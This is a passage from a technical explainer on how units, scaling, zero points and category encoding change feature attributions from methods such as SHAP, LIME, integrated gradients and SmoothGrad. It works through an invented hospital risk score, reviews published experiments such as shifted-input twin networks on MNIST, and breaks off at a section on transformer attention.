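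The size of the neighbourhood makes little difference for the risk score, because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere. When the model is curved, the size determines which part of the curve LIME fits with a straight line.

**SmoothGrad** adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages their gradients, which removes speckles from saliency maps. For images, the noise usually has one standard deviation for the whole input, often 10% to 20% of the gap between the input's largest and smallest values. This works for pixels because they share a scale. The invented patient's readings are 150 mmHg, 1.8 mg/dL and 39 °C, so noise at 15% of the gap would have a standard deviation of 22 in each reading's own unit, and nearly half of the noisy copies would have a negative creatinine level. If creatinine is measured in µmol/L instead, its reading becomes 159 and the standard deviation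 falls to 18, which for creatinine is only 0.2 mg/dL.

Suppose a model's creatinine term is 0.5 · max(creatinine − 1.5, 0), which is flat up to 1.5 mg/dL and rises after that. For a patient above 1.5 mg/dL, the slope is 0.5 points per mg/dL. The smoothed slope is 0.5 times the share of noisy copies above 1.5 mg/dL. In points per mg/dL, that is 0.25 if the laboratory uses mg/dL and 0.46 if it uses µmol/L. Multiplying by the difference from the baseline cancels the factor of 88.4 in the slope, but the results still differ because the noise represents a different spread of patients in each unit. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch networks, uses a noise level of 1 by default, which is reasonable if the inputs are already in standard deviations but otherwise arbitrary.

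**Conditional SHAP** has to decide which patients count as similar enough to average over. A window of one unit either way would include almost everyone if creatinine is in mg/dL and almost nobody if it is in µmol/L. Sundararajan and Najmi avoid this by setting their windows in standard deviations. The R package shapr can use the Mahalanobis distance instead:

d² = (x − y)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (x − y)

Here x and y are two patients and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. If the features are uncorrelated, this is the sum of the squared differences between the patients, with each difference measured in standard deviations. If the features are correlated, it also avoids counting the same difference twice. When the distance uses both of a patient's blood pressure readings, replacing them with their mean and difference doesn't change it.

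**Nearest counterfactuals** are the smallest changes to a person's data that would change a decision. The distance decides which change is the smallest, so units matter even for a linear model. Suppose the hospital gives extra monitoring to everyone above a certain score, and the patient is 0.2 points above it. Lowering pressure by 10 mmHg, creatinine by 0.4 mg/dL or temperature by 0.67 °C would each be enough. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest counterfactual changes only one feature:

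| Scale for the distance | Pressure | Creatinine | Temperature | Nearest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings, mg/dL | 10 | 0.4 | 0.67 | Creatinine |
| Raw readings, µmol/L | 10 | 35.4 | 0.67 | Temperature |
| Standard deviations, general ward | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Pressure |
| Standard deviations, dialysis unit | 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.1 | Creatinine |

The general ward has standard deviations of 20 mmHg, 0.4 mg/dL and 0.6 °C. The dialysis unit differs only in creatinine, with a standard deviation of 3.0 mg/dL. A common method for counterfactuals instead divides by the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that ignores extreme values. Dividing by either measure makes the answer independent of the unit but dependent on whose data the software used to compute the spread.

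### Standardised effects in the risk score

The standardised effect of a feature is its slope times its standard deviation. On the general ward, the three effects are

pressure: 0.02 · 20 = 0.40

creatinine: 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.20

temperature: 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18

These effects are in points of the score, so they can be ranked, and they stay the same if creatinine is measured in µmol/L. When the same model is used in the dialysis unit, creatinine's effect becomes 0.5 · 3.0 = 1.5, and creatinine moves from second place to first because the population is different.

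Many pipelines standardise the features before they reach the network. The network's gradient then consists of standardised effects, whether or not the analyst intended that. Sarle advises computing the means and standard deviations from the training data and using the same numbers for all later data. A network trained on the general ward will therefore still divide creatinine by 0.4 when a dialysis unit uses it, and its gradient for creatinine will still be 0.20. This makes the gradient consistent between hospitals, but its ranking of features reflects their spread among the general ward's patients, not the dialysis unit's.

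Charts of average absolute SHAP values depend on the population in the same way. The average is about 0.8 times the standardised effect by Kumar and Chandran's formula, which gives 0.16 for creatinine on the general ward and 1.2 in the dialysis unit. Objections to standardised effects as a measure of importance therefore apply to these charts too, but not to the IG attributions for one patient, which are the same in both places as long as the baseline patient is the same.

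In regression, standardising a coefficient usually also means dividing by the standard deviation of the outcome, so every standardised coefficient depends on the spread of all the features. Suppose the outcome is the risk score and the features are independent. The score then has a standard deviation of 0.48 on the general ward and 1.56 in the dialysis unit. Pressure's standardised coefficient is 0.83 on the ward but only 0.26 in the unit, although pressure has the same weight and spread in both places.

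### The dispute over standardising

Standardising needs no expert judgement, works for hundreds of features at once and gives two analysts with the same data the same result. Sarle recommends it as a default "for lack of better prior information". It is also useful for explaining why scores differ within a group. Among dialysis patients, for example, creatinine is the right explanation for large differences in scores because it varies a great deal. A feature that has the same value for every patient explains none of the differences, even if its weight is large.

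Critics object that people read the rescaled coefficient as the strength of an effect. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) made this case to epidemiologists in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*. The best-known critic in political science is King (1986), in *How Not to Lie With Statistics*. As Gelman summarises the objection in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (2008), a predictor with a wider range gets a different rescaled coefficient even if the regression model is the same. *Standardized and Unstandardized Coefficients in Causal Analysis* likewise advises against using standardised coefficients to compare causal relationships across populations or to establish causal laws. Someone who compared the rescaled coefficients for the general ward and the dialysis unit, 0.20 and 1.5, might conclude that a rise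 in creatinine is more dangerous for dialysis patients, but the score adds 0.5 points per mg/dL for everyone.

The standard deviation of a sample can also be a poor estimate of the spread in the population it came from. Baguley (2010), in *When correlations go bad*, warns psychologists against routinely standardising. The deeper problem, in Baguley's view, is that anything that affects the sample's standard deviation but not the population's can distort the standardised effect. A study that admits only patients with mild fevers will understate temperature's effect. A thermometer with random errors will inflate it if the model stays fixed. For example, errors with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C would raise the standard deviation of the readings from 0.6 to 1.0 °C and temperature's effect from 0.18 to 0.30, above creatinine's.

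Gelman also cites Bring, who pointed out in 1994 that the two factors in a standardised effect don't match. The slope describes the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, but the standard deviation measures how much that feature varies when the others vary too. Suppose creatinine and pressure have a correlation of 0.8 on the general ward and follow a joint normal distribution. Among patients with the same pressure, the standard deviation of creatinine is then 0.4 · √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.24 mg/dL. Multiplying the slope by this standard deviation gives creatinine an effect of 0.12 instead of 0.20. That is below temperature's effect, which stays at 0.18 if temperature is unrelated to the other two features.

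King (1991), a critic of standardised coefficients, still called them usually problematic in *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference*, but credited the political scientist Robert Luskin with clarifying how to extract some useful information from them. Critics and defenders are partly answering different questions. Standardised effects can describe which features produce the variation in scores within a named population. Slopes with their units are safer for comparing two models, or one model in two hospitals.

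### Two standard deviations

Gelman's compromise divides by two standard deviations instead of one, mainly to deal with yes-or-no features. Suppose the risk score also adds 0.3 points for patients with diabetes, and half of the patients have it. The diabetes feature is 1 for half the patients and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by one standard deviation gives diabetes an effect of 0.15. That is the effect of changing the feature by 0.5, but the feature can only change by 1. Dividing by two standard deviations gives 0.3, which is the actual difference diabetes makes to a patient's score.

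Gelman therefore divides each numeric feature by two standard deviations and leaves yes-or-no features unscaled. The effects are then 0.80 for pressure, 0.40 for creatinine, 0.36 for temperature and 0.30 for diabetes. Dividing by one standard deviation instead would halve the first three effects and move diabetes from fourth place to second, ahead of creatinine at 0.20. Two standard deviations cover the gap between a fairly low value (one standard deviation below the mean) and a fairly high one (one above), which is a fairer comparison with having or not having a disease.

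By default, the R function in Gelman and Su's *Function for Standardizing by Centering and Dividing by 2 sd's* centres yes-or-no features without dividing them by two standard deviations. This matters for rare conditions. If only 1% of patients had diabetes, the feature's standard deviation would be about 0.1, so two standard deviations would be about a fifth of the difference between having the disease and not having it.

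Gelman's rule makes numeric and yes-or-no features more comparable within one dataset. It does not resolve King's objection, because the dialysis unit still changes creatinine's effect from 0.40 to 3.0.

### Sarle on the importance of network inputs

Some analysts have tried to read the importance of inputs directly from a neural network's weights. The FAQ's entry on measuring the importance of inputs refers readers to a separate document and to a bibliography, with the warning "don't believe everything you read in those papers". In a SAS user forum, rboire wanted to use a network's weights to measure the importance of its variables. A reply cited Sarle's document and advised against this because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model.

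Standardising the inputs removes only one source of this ambiguity. Measuring creatinine in µmol/L no longer shrinks its first-layer weights, but the hidden neurons can still be rescaled, so different weights can compute the same function.

Sarle's advice on scaling is about preparing data for training and shouldn't be used to find out which inputs matter. In a network that uses distances, the scale of an input partly reflects a prior belief about how much that input matters, and an explanation that uses the same scale will depend on that belief too.

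### Other yardsticks

All the alternatives to the standard deviation put some other yardstick s in its place and multiply it by the slope. The table gives the results for the invented score, with plausible values for a ward where a few patients have high creatinine levels:

| Yardstick | Formula | Pressure | Creatinine | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | √(Σ(xᵢ − mean)² / (N − 1)) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
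| Range | max − min | 2.40 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Median absolute deviation | median of \|xᵢ − median\| | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Ranks | 75th percentile − 25th percentile | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1% of the patient's reading | 0.01 · x | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.12 |
| Clinically meaningful step | 10 mmHg, 0.3 mg/dL, 1 °C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The values in each row don't depend on the units, except for temperature in the 1% row, which depends on using Celsius. Sizes can be compared only within a row. Pressure ranks first in four rows and temperature in two, and creatinine ranks second only in the standard deviation row.

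**The range** is easy to explain, but it depends on the two most extreme patients and tends to grow as the dataset grows. Suppose the ward has 100 patients with creatinine levels between 0.6 and 2.6 mg/dL, a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. One new patient with a level of 12.6 raises the range from 2.0 to 12.0 and creatinine's effect from 1.0 to 6.0. The standard deviation rises less sharply, from 0.4 to 1.2, but still enough to move creatinine ahead of pressure.

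One extreme patient hardly changes the median absolute deviation, because a single value barely moves a median. Sarle recommends such robust measures when the inputs contain outliers, but they can miss real variation. If 60% of patients take no medicines and the rest take between one and ten, the median number is 0 and so is the median absolute deviation. A distance that divides by it is then undefined, and the software has to substitute another number.

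**Ranks** replace each reading with its position among the patients. In the table, the yardstick for ranks is the interquartile range, the step from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The course text *Standardizing/Rescaling in Regression Models* uses this range to rescale a regression of species numbers on area and elevation. An increasing transformation such as a logarithm leaves these positions unchanged, so ranks suit ordinal features like pain ratings. But equal steps in rank are unequal steps in the measurement. If pressure follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile means a rise of 5 mmHg and adds 0.10 points, while moving from the 89th to the 99th means a rise of 22 mmHg and adds 0.44 points.

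**Elasticities** describe percentage changes. The elasticity of a prediction with respect to a feature is

elasticity = (x / f) · ∂f/∂x

which is roughly the percentage by which the prediction rises if the feature rises by 1%. The units of both the feature and the output cancel. For the importing firm, all three elasticities are 1, because a 1% rise in the amount, the price or the currency rate raises spending by 1%.

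The numerator of this formula is x · ∂f/∂x, which is gradient × input, so elasticities also depend on the zero point. One per cent of 39 °C is 0.39 degrees, but 1% of the same temperature in kelvin is 3.1 degrees, so switching to kelvin would raise temperature's entry in the table from 0.12 to 0.94. The output also needs a natural zero for percentage changes in it to be meaningful. Cost has one, but log-odds are zero at a probability of one half, so their elasticities become very large near that probability even though nothing unusual happens to the patient.

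Percentage changes are useful when there are several reasonable ways to express the same ratio-scale quantity. Sarle's (1997) guide to measurement theory, included in *Neural Network FAQ, part 1 of 7*, gives the example of a car's fuel efficiency, which we can record in miles per gallon or gallons per mile. Analyzing one may give quite different results from analyzing the other. The logarithms of the two differ only in sign, so Sarle suggests starting a regression from the logarithm. Likewise, switching between the two measures only reverses the sign of an elasticity.

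A **meaningful step** is a change in a feature whose size is chosen from knowledge of the subject. For example, a rise in creatinine of 0.3 mg/dL within two days is one of the standard criteria for acute kidney injury, so 0.3 mg/dL is a reasonable step for a hospital score. The step is the same change when converted to 26.5 µmol/L, and it is the same on the general ward as in the dialysis unit, although doctors may see less reason to use it for patients whose kidneys have already failed. The drawback is that someone has to justify the step for every feature. A lender could also abuse the choice by picking a step of one dollar to make income look unimportant.

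Baguley makes a related case for keeping original units that readers know. Baguley doubts that a standardised difference of 0.20 is easier to interpret than a difference of 3 IQ points, even though the standard deviation of IQ is widely known. For less familiar scales, readers would have to look up the standard deviation to tell whether a standardised effect was a fraction of a point or several points.

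In a nonlinear model, the same step has different effects for different patients, so choosing a step does not yet give a single effect. Gelman and Pardoe, in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*, extend the regression coefficient to such models. They calculate the difference in expected outcome per unit difference in one input and average it over a population. The result has a unit, such as points per mg/dL, so it can be multiplied by any of these step sizes. It also depends on the population, in this case because the patients determine which parts of the curve enter the average.

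### Dimensionless inputs

Physicists can remove units by taking ratios, which doesn't require choosing a population or a step. In Sarle's example, a network classifies plants by species from their stem length, leaf length and leaf width. The specimens are at different stages of growth, so their size does little to distinguish their species. Dividing each length by the plant's overall size gives ratios that describe its shape and are the same in centimetres and inches.

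Dimensional analysis does this systematically. Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionless machine learning*, use it to build models that are units-equivariant, which means that if we convert the inputs to new units, the output changes by exactly the matching conversion. Their method has four steps:

1. Write the unit of each input as a product of powers of base units. A joule, for example, is kg¹ · m² · s⁻².
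2. Find products of powers of the inputs in which all the units cancel.
3. Train an ordinary model on these dimensionless products.
4. Multiply its prediction by a product of the original inputs that has the unit of the desired output.

In symbols, if uᵢ is the list of exponents for input xᵢ, each dimensionless feature is

ξ = x₁^a₁ · x₂^a₂ · … · x_d^a_d, with a₁·u₁ + a₂·u₂ + … + a_d·u_d = 0

The number of independent dimensionless features is the number of inputs minus the number of independent units. For example, three velocities contain both metres and seconds, but always in the same combination, so they have one independent unit and give two dimensionless ratios. The Buckingham Pi theorem (1914) shows that every units-equivariant function can be written in terms of dimensionless quantities, so using only these features does not rule out any such function.

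Sometimes the units determine a formula except for a constant factor. If the inputs are a length L, an acceleration g and a mass m, and the output is a time, the formula must be a constant times √(L/g). Mass cannot appear, because no other input contains kilograms to cancel it. The elasticities are therefore ½ for the length and −½ for the acceleration, and no data are needed to find them.

### Experiments with units-equivariant models

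Villar and colleagues first used regression to recover the formula for the energy of a weight swinging on a spring. Of the 187,500 possible products of powers of the inputs up to a fixed degree, only 286 were dimensionless. With those 286, the regression found the correct formula and predicted new cases to within the computer's rounding error. When they added 500 randomly chosen products with units, the error was about ten times larger and the regression no longer found the right coefficients.

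They then trained networks to predict the motion of two such weights, one hanging from the other. The baseline network received ordinary inputs and the other received dimensionless ones. The networks had the same number of parameters. The table shows their average relative errors:

| Test data | Ordinary inputs | Dimensionless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in training | 0.0055 | 0.0061 |
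| All inputs containing kilograms multiplied by a common factor of 3 to 7 | 0.3669 | 0.0089 |
| Wider range of masses, spring constants and lengths | 0.1885 | 0.0435 |

The result in the second row follows from the design, because multiplying all the masses and related quantities by the same factor leaves every dimensionless input unchanged. The ordinary network was not trained on such large numbers. The third row is better evidence of a practical benefit, since the new values change the dimensionless inputs too. The dimensionless network had no advantage on data similar to the training data.

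In a third experiment, linear regressions predicted the density of vegetation in a simulated dry landscape from quantities such as rainfall and the rate at which water soaks into the soil. A regression on dimensionless features had a mean squared error of 12.6, compared with 26.3 for a regression on the original parameters and their inverses. Part of this gain may have come from representing interactions between parameters rather than from removing the units. The dimensionless features were products of several parameters, while the other regression included no products and so could not represent interactions.

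### When dimensional analysis has nothing to offer

The method requires a complete list of the relevant quantities, including constants of nature. Villar and colleagues demonstrate this with the light that a hot object gives off. The inputs are the wavelength λ, the temperature T, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k, which converts temperature into energy. These have four independent units, so they cannot be combined into a dimensionless feature. The only possible formula is a constant times c·k·T/λ⁴, which fits long wavelengths very well and short ones badly. The missing quantity is Planck's constant h, which was unknown until around 1900. Adding it gives one dimensionless feature, h·c/(λ·k·T), and the correct law depends on it. The method cannot detect that a constant is missing. In *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, Villar and colleagues compare the search for missing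 inputs to the search for confounders in causal inference.

The hospital score also lacks dimensionless features, and no constant of nature will fix this. Pressure has the unit kg/(m·s²), creatinine kg/m³ and temperature kelvin. Only pressure contains seconds and only temperature contains kelvin, so neither can be part of a dimensionless product, and creatinine is not dimensionless by itself. A units-equivariant risk score with only these inputs would therefore give every patient the same number.

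The actual score can add different measurements because its weights have units, such as 0.02 points per mmHg, that convert each measurement to points. These weights are dimensional constants too, but they come from patient data. No physical law determines how much pressure should affect the score as much as 1 mg/dL of creatinine, so dimensional analysis can't supply that conversion factor.

With more measurements, we could form some ratios, such as the upper blood pressure reading divided by the lower one, or the creatinine level in urine divided by the level in blood. These ratios can be medically useful, but each compares two quantities of the same kind. Dividing creatinine by the upper limit of its normal range also gives a pure number, but someone had to choose that limit, so this is a form of dividing by a meaningful step.

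Villar and colleagues do not expect the method to help with standard image recognition, where all the pixels have the same unit and nobody knows which physical quantities distinguish a panda from a kitten. They see the most promise in simulations and in the search for formulas, where researchers often know all the inputs and constants. Their definition covers changes of scale but not of zero point, so temperatures have to be in kelvin.

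Even when features can be made dimensionless, their slopes aren't automatically comparable. If a ratio r has no unit, neither does r², and both are valid inputs. At r = 2, a model that computes ln r has a slope of 1/2 with respect to r and 1/8 with respect to r². To rank such slopes, an analyst still has to choose a scale for each feature. The analyst can instead apply IG or Baseline Shapley to the whole pipeline, including the step that forms the ratios, to divide the prediction among the original measurements. However, those methods were already independent of the units without that step.

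## Experiments on inputs: shifting, rescaling and re-encoding the data

The chain rule and the proofs determine how attributions respond to a compensated change of unit or zero point. Experiments on trained models can check these results and show how visible the changes in attributions are. They also cover grouping a feature's values into bands and training a new model on rescaled data, which the proofs do not.

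### Twin networks for handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues presented the best-known of these experiments at a workshop of the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The digits were white on black, with black pixels encoded as 0 and white pixels as 1.

They then built a copy of the network for images in which black is −1 and white is 0. The copy needed no training because it uses the original weights, with first-layer biases that cancel the shift. The two networks therefore give identical scores for every digit, and both classify 98.3% of the digits correctly. Any difference between their heatmaps must come from the attribution method.

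Kindermans and colleagues use the term "input invariance" for the requirement that a saliency method be only as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is. Here the transformation does not change the predictions, so the two heatmaps should be identical.

Raw gradients passed this test, as did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, which try to recover the input patterns that activate a network's higher layers. PatternAttribution and IG with a black baseline also passed. Gradient × input, LRP and IG with a baseline of zeros failed. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

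The two IG results differ because of what the baselines depict. For the black baseline, Kindermans and colleagues set every pixel to the lowest value in the data, which is 0 for the original network and −1 for the twin, so the baseline is a black image for both. A baseline of zeros is black for the original network but white for the twin, so IG compared the same digit with two different images.

### The checkerboard and the cat

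Kindermans and colleagues next used a shift that varied across pixels. They added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The predictions stayed the same, but the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps of gradient × input, LRP and IG, even when IG used the black baseline. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution was unaffected.

The black baseline failed because it had the same value at every pixel. After the shift, a pixel without ink has the checkerboard's value at that point, so a black image is encoded as a checkerboard, and a uniform image no longer represents black. Using each pixel's lowest value in the data as the baseline would have solved the problem, because adding an image to every input shifts that baseline by the same image.

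The last test planted a hand-drawn cat in the explanation of a digit. For one chosen image, let x be a pixel's value, g the slope at that pixel and s the attribution the pixel should receive to draw the cat. The required shift is

m = s/g − x

because gradient × input then gives g · (x + m) = s. For example, a pixel with a value of 0.2 and a slope of 0.5 needs a shift of 0.2 to get an attribution of 0.2.

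If the slope is only 0.01, getting the same attribution requires a shift of 19.8. Kindermans and colleagues kept all shifts between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, which means such a pixel gets an attribution of only 0.005. Even so, a cat was visible in the heatmaps. They designed the shift for gradient × input, but it also worked on LRP and on IG with either baseline.

A person looking at the heatmap would notice a cat. Kindermans and colleagues worry more about models for sound or text, where a similar manipulation would be hard to spot.

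### Rescaling reverses many of the results

All these tests changed only the zero point. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only one kind of transformation, a constant shift. They also remark that gradients would not be invariant between networks with different weights, even if the predictions were identical. A change of scale produces such a pair of networks.

Suppose we multiply the pixel values in the left half of every image by 10 and divide the matching first-layer weights by 10. The predictions stay the same, but the gradients in the left half become ten times smaller, so that half of a gradient heatmap fades. Gradient × input doesn't change, because the larger pixel values cancel the smaller gradients and zero still means black. Multiplying every pixel by 10 would not have revealed the problem, because all the gradients would have shrunk by the same factor.

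The table combines the published results with calculations for the cases that the experiment did not cover, using the encoding in which black is 0:

| Method | Same shift for every pixel | Checkerboard shift | Left half × 10 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backprop | Same | Same (calculated) | Changes |
| PatternNet | Same | Same (calculated) | Changes |
| Gradient × input, LRP | Changes | Changes | Same |
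| IG, baseline of zeros | Changes | Changes | Same |
| IG, uniform black baseline | Same | Changes | Same |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same | Same |

PatternAttribution passes the last test because it multiplies each weight by a pattern based on how the pixel varies with the neuron's output. The weight shrinks by a factor of 10 and the pattern grows by the same factor, so their product stays the same. PatternNet uses the pattern without the weight, so its attributions grow by a factor of 10.

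Shift tests don't detect whether attributions depend on a feature's unit, so on their own they could make raw gradients seem more reliable than gradient × input. A later test, the Input Invariance metric in Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, has the same limitation. It shifts the input, adjusts the model's bias and checks whether the attributions stay the same. The metric supports only a constant shift, −1 by default, so raw gradients pass although they depend on every feature's unit.

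Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, tested a change of both scale and zero point. They predicted house values in New Taipei City from six features with a Gaussian process, a model that bases its predictions on similar cases in the training data. They applied IG to one house with and without normalising the inputs, using the average house as the baseline. The input values looked quite different, but the attributions were identical. One house is weak evidence, but the proof shows that the attributions must match for every house, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code is correct.

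### A baseline that moves with the data

Five years after the twin-network experiment, Tan (2022) replied to it directly in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objecting that the comparison between the two IG baselines "lacks fairness" because the black baseline moved with the data while the baseline of zeros stayed fixed. Tan repeated the experiment with a uniform shift of 0.5 and added the same 0.5 to the baseline of zeros. IG then gave the same heatmap before and after the shift, as the calculations predict, because the shift cancels in the difference between input and baseline.

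Tan also tried a cross-shaped shift and reports being unable to recover the original explanation, even after applying the same shift to the baseline. Tan concludes that the shifted network is effectively a new model. This can't be right for a properly compensated network, because the shift cancels at each pixel separately, whatever its shape. Some part of the experiment, such as the biases or the baseline, probably did not get the full shift.

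Tan's supporting evidence is a curve showing how uncertain the network's predictions are for images of uniform brightness. The curve changed shape after the cross-shaped shift, but this is to be expected because the two curves describe different sets of images. An image that was uniform in the old encoding contains a cross in the new one.

Tan's proposed baseline is the input for which the network is most undecided between the classes. This choice is more robust to changes of encoding than Tan's argument suggests, because under any invertible conversion, the converted version of that input leaves the compensated network most undecided. However, Tan searches for the input by gradient ascent, whose path depends on the units, so the search could end at a different input if there are several candidates.

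The reply limits what we can conclude from IG's failure. A heatmap that explains the difference from a white image should not match one that explains the difference from a black image, and both can be correct. Sarpong and Commey likewise hold that attributions have meaning only relative to stated assumptions, including the reference. Kindermans and colleagues themselves say that IG's invariance depends on the choice of baseline.

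Gradient × input and LRP have no baseline setting that a user could convert, so the criticism still applies to them. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data in a way that cancels the shift would help. For example, subtracting each pixel's own mean would remove the checkerboard and the cat. They do not consider normalisation a general solution, because other transformations could still cause failures.

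### Age bands and merged categories

The experiments by Hwang and colleagues do not show that SHAP depends on units, although they are easy to misread that way. They used two datasets from a 2018 US census survey in Virginia. One has 46,144 people and eight features for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. The other has 25,524 people and 16 features for predicting whether someone has public health insurance. The models were boosted decision trees (XGBoost), not neural networks.

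In the example where banding moved one person's age from first to fifth place, the model stayed the same. The researchers also ran tests in which they trained a new model for each set of bands. Age generally became more important as the number of bands increased, because finer bands retain more information. Where age had been a person's most important feature, it often fell by three to five places.

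The largest reported shift is 20 places. A feature can't move 20 places in a list of eight, so the ranking must have counted the columns produced by one-hot encoding, which gives each category of a feature its own column of zeros and ones. Many of these columns can have small attributions, so a modest change in age's attribution can move age many places.

When the researchers merged the White and Black categories of the race feature, the importance of race in the insurance data fell close to zero. They suspect that being White was a strong signal by itself and that merging diluted it.

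Merging categories discards information, as banding does, so neither is a change of unit. The results therefore do not contradict the proofs for Baseline Shapley and SHAP.

The researchers used an automatic search to find band boundaries that make age look unimportant, and found that the banding affects the predictions. They measured fidelity, the share of people for whom the attributions still add up to the original decision. A compensated unit change would give 100% fidelity. On the income data, fidelity was about 95% with seven bands and 89% with two, so with two bands more than one explanation in ten implied the wrong decision.

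It is also unclear whether the model stayed fixed throughout these searches. Hwang and colleagues say it did when describing the set-up, but their formal definition trains the model on the banded feature. The searches therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of the bands from the effect of retraining.

Some re-encodings do preserve all the information. Renumbering the categories of race loses nothing, and neither does one-hot encoding. But one-hot encoding replaces one feature with several, and an attribution method that treats the columns separately can give them shares that are hard to interpret. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) avoids this by including the preprocessing in the model that it explains:

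f(x) = g(T(x))

Here T encodes the features and g makes the prediction from the encoded values. SHAP switches the original features on and off, so a feature such as race or occupation gets a single attribution no matter how many columns T creates.

### How much bands change an explanation

Patel also treated the encoding as part of the model. A random forest trained on the 1994 census data took 106 columns as input, but SHAP and LIME explained its predictions in terms of 12 features. If they had used the columns instead, occupation alone would have received 15 attributions.

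Patel grouped age into three, five or ten bands, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and explained the unchanged forest's predictions for 120 people. KernelSHAP and LIME use random samples, so their results vary between runs even if nothing else changes. Patel measured this variation by rerunning each method with different random numbers.

For KernelSHAP, the change in age's attribution was larger than this noise for all six sets of bands. The typical change was 59 times the noise with three bands of equal width, but only 2.4 times with ten bands that each held the same number of data points. For LIME, the change exceeded the noise only with three bands, so an analyst who compared single runs could not have distinguished the effect of finer bands from chance.

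The rankings were much more stable than those in the study by Hwang and colleagues. The median rank correlation between the old and new orders never fell below 0.979, and for a typical person the top three features stayed the same. With SHAP and the coarsest equal-width bands, however, age itself moved at least one place for 80% of people.

Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Patel ranked 12 features instead of encoded columns and reported typical values, while Hwang and colleagues highlighted people for whom age had been most important. The studies also used different models and datasets.

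Checking the model's decisions would not have revealed the changes that Patel found. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people. Another 45% to 94% kept the same predicted class but had a change in age's SHAP value that was unusually large compared with the noise.

### Retraining networks on rescaled data

Most analysts who switch from raw to standardised data also train a new network, so a change in the attributions can come from the network, the attribution method or both.

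Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, studied this with artificial data. The outcome was a sum of effects of 12 features, plus noise, so they knew how much each feature contributed. They trained networks on data prepared in three ways:

- no scaling
- z-scores, which subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation
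- max-abs scaling, which divides each feature by its largest absolute value

They repeated each simulation 200 times. To score a method, they calculated the correlation between a feature's attributions and its true effects over 1,000 test cases.

With z-scores, most methods other than raw gradients recovered the effects well. Without scaling or with max-abs scaling, methods that use a zero baseline became less accurate and less stable as the effects became more complex. IG and DeepLIFT did well in all three cases when the baseline was the mean of each feature.

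This pattern matches the calculations, since z-scoring moves each feature's zero to its mean, whereas max-abs scaling leaves a badly placed zero where it was.

Koenen and Wright applied IG with both baselines to the same networks, so training can't explain why one baseline did worse than the other. The networks also predicted about equally well with all three ways of scaling the numerical features.

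For linear effects, the baseline of zero did little harm, partly because the score is a correlation, which is unaffected by adding a constant to every attribution. If a feature's effect is w·x, subtracting a baseline r changes every attribution by the same constant, w·r. In the hospital example, switching to Fahrenheit changes the gradient × input attribution for temperature from 11.7 to 17.0 points, but the score would not reflect this. With nonlinear effects, the slope varies between cases, so the error varies too and lowers the correlation.

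Koenen and Wright also compared ways of encoding categories. Numbering the categories, which gives them an artificial order and zero point, again reduced the accuracy of methods with a baseline of zero. The simulations used only plain networks and independent features without interactions, so they do not show how large these effects are in typical applications.

A later version of the shift test shows how the effect of retraining can be mistaken for a fault of the attribution method. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) measured the invariance of gradients by the rank correlation between the attributions before and after the shift. For raw gradients, the correlation was only 0.50 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. For SmoothGrad, it was 0.59 on MNIST.

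For twins like those in the 2017 experiment, raw gradients would score exactly 1, because a compensated shift doesn't change any slope. The paper suggests that the CIFAR10 scores may be low because the network is only 59% accurate, but an inaccurate network and its twin also have identical gradients. More likely, the researchers trained the networks separately on the original and shifted data. If so, the scores mostly measure how much gradients differ between two training runs, and SmoothGrad's higher score shows that averaging reduces this difference.

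Patel's study includes a small comparison of a fixed and a retrained model. Grouping ages into five equal-count bands while keeping the forest unchanged typically changed age's share of the total SHAP attribution by 1.0 percentage point. Training a new forest on the banded ages changed it by 2.0 points, although the two forests predicted almost equally well. Patel cautions that this comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the new forest differs in both its training data and its parameters. Training two forests on the same unbanded ages with different random seeds would show how much of the extra change comes from retraining alone.

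## Measurements inside transformers: attention weights, rollout and vector norms

Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values treat a network as a function from inputs to outputs. Many analyses of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, use numbers from inside the network instead. These numbers have no stated units, but some depend on scales that could be different without affecting any prediction.

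A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words, image patches or the columns of a table, and stores a vector for each one. In every layer, several attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. It compares token i's query with every token's key and turns the results into attention weights αᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1 over all j. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights and multiplies the average by a matrix called the output projection. The layer adds the results from all its heads to the token's old vector. This addition is the residual connection, and the running total that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream. The layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and some normalisation steps.

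### Attention rollout

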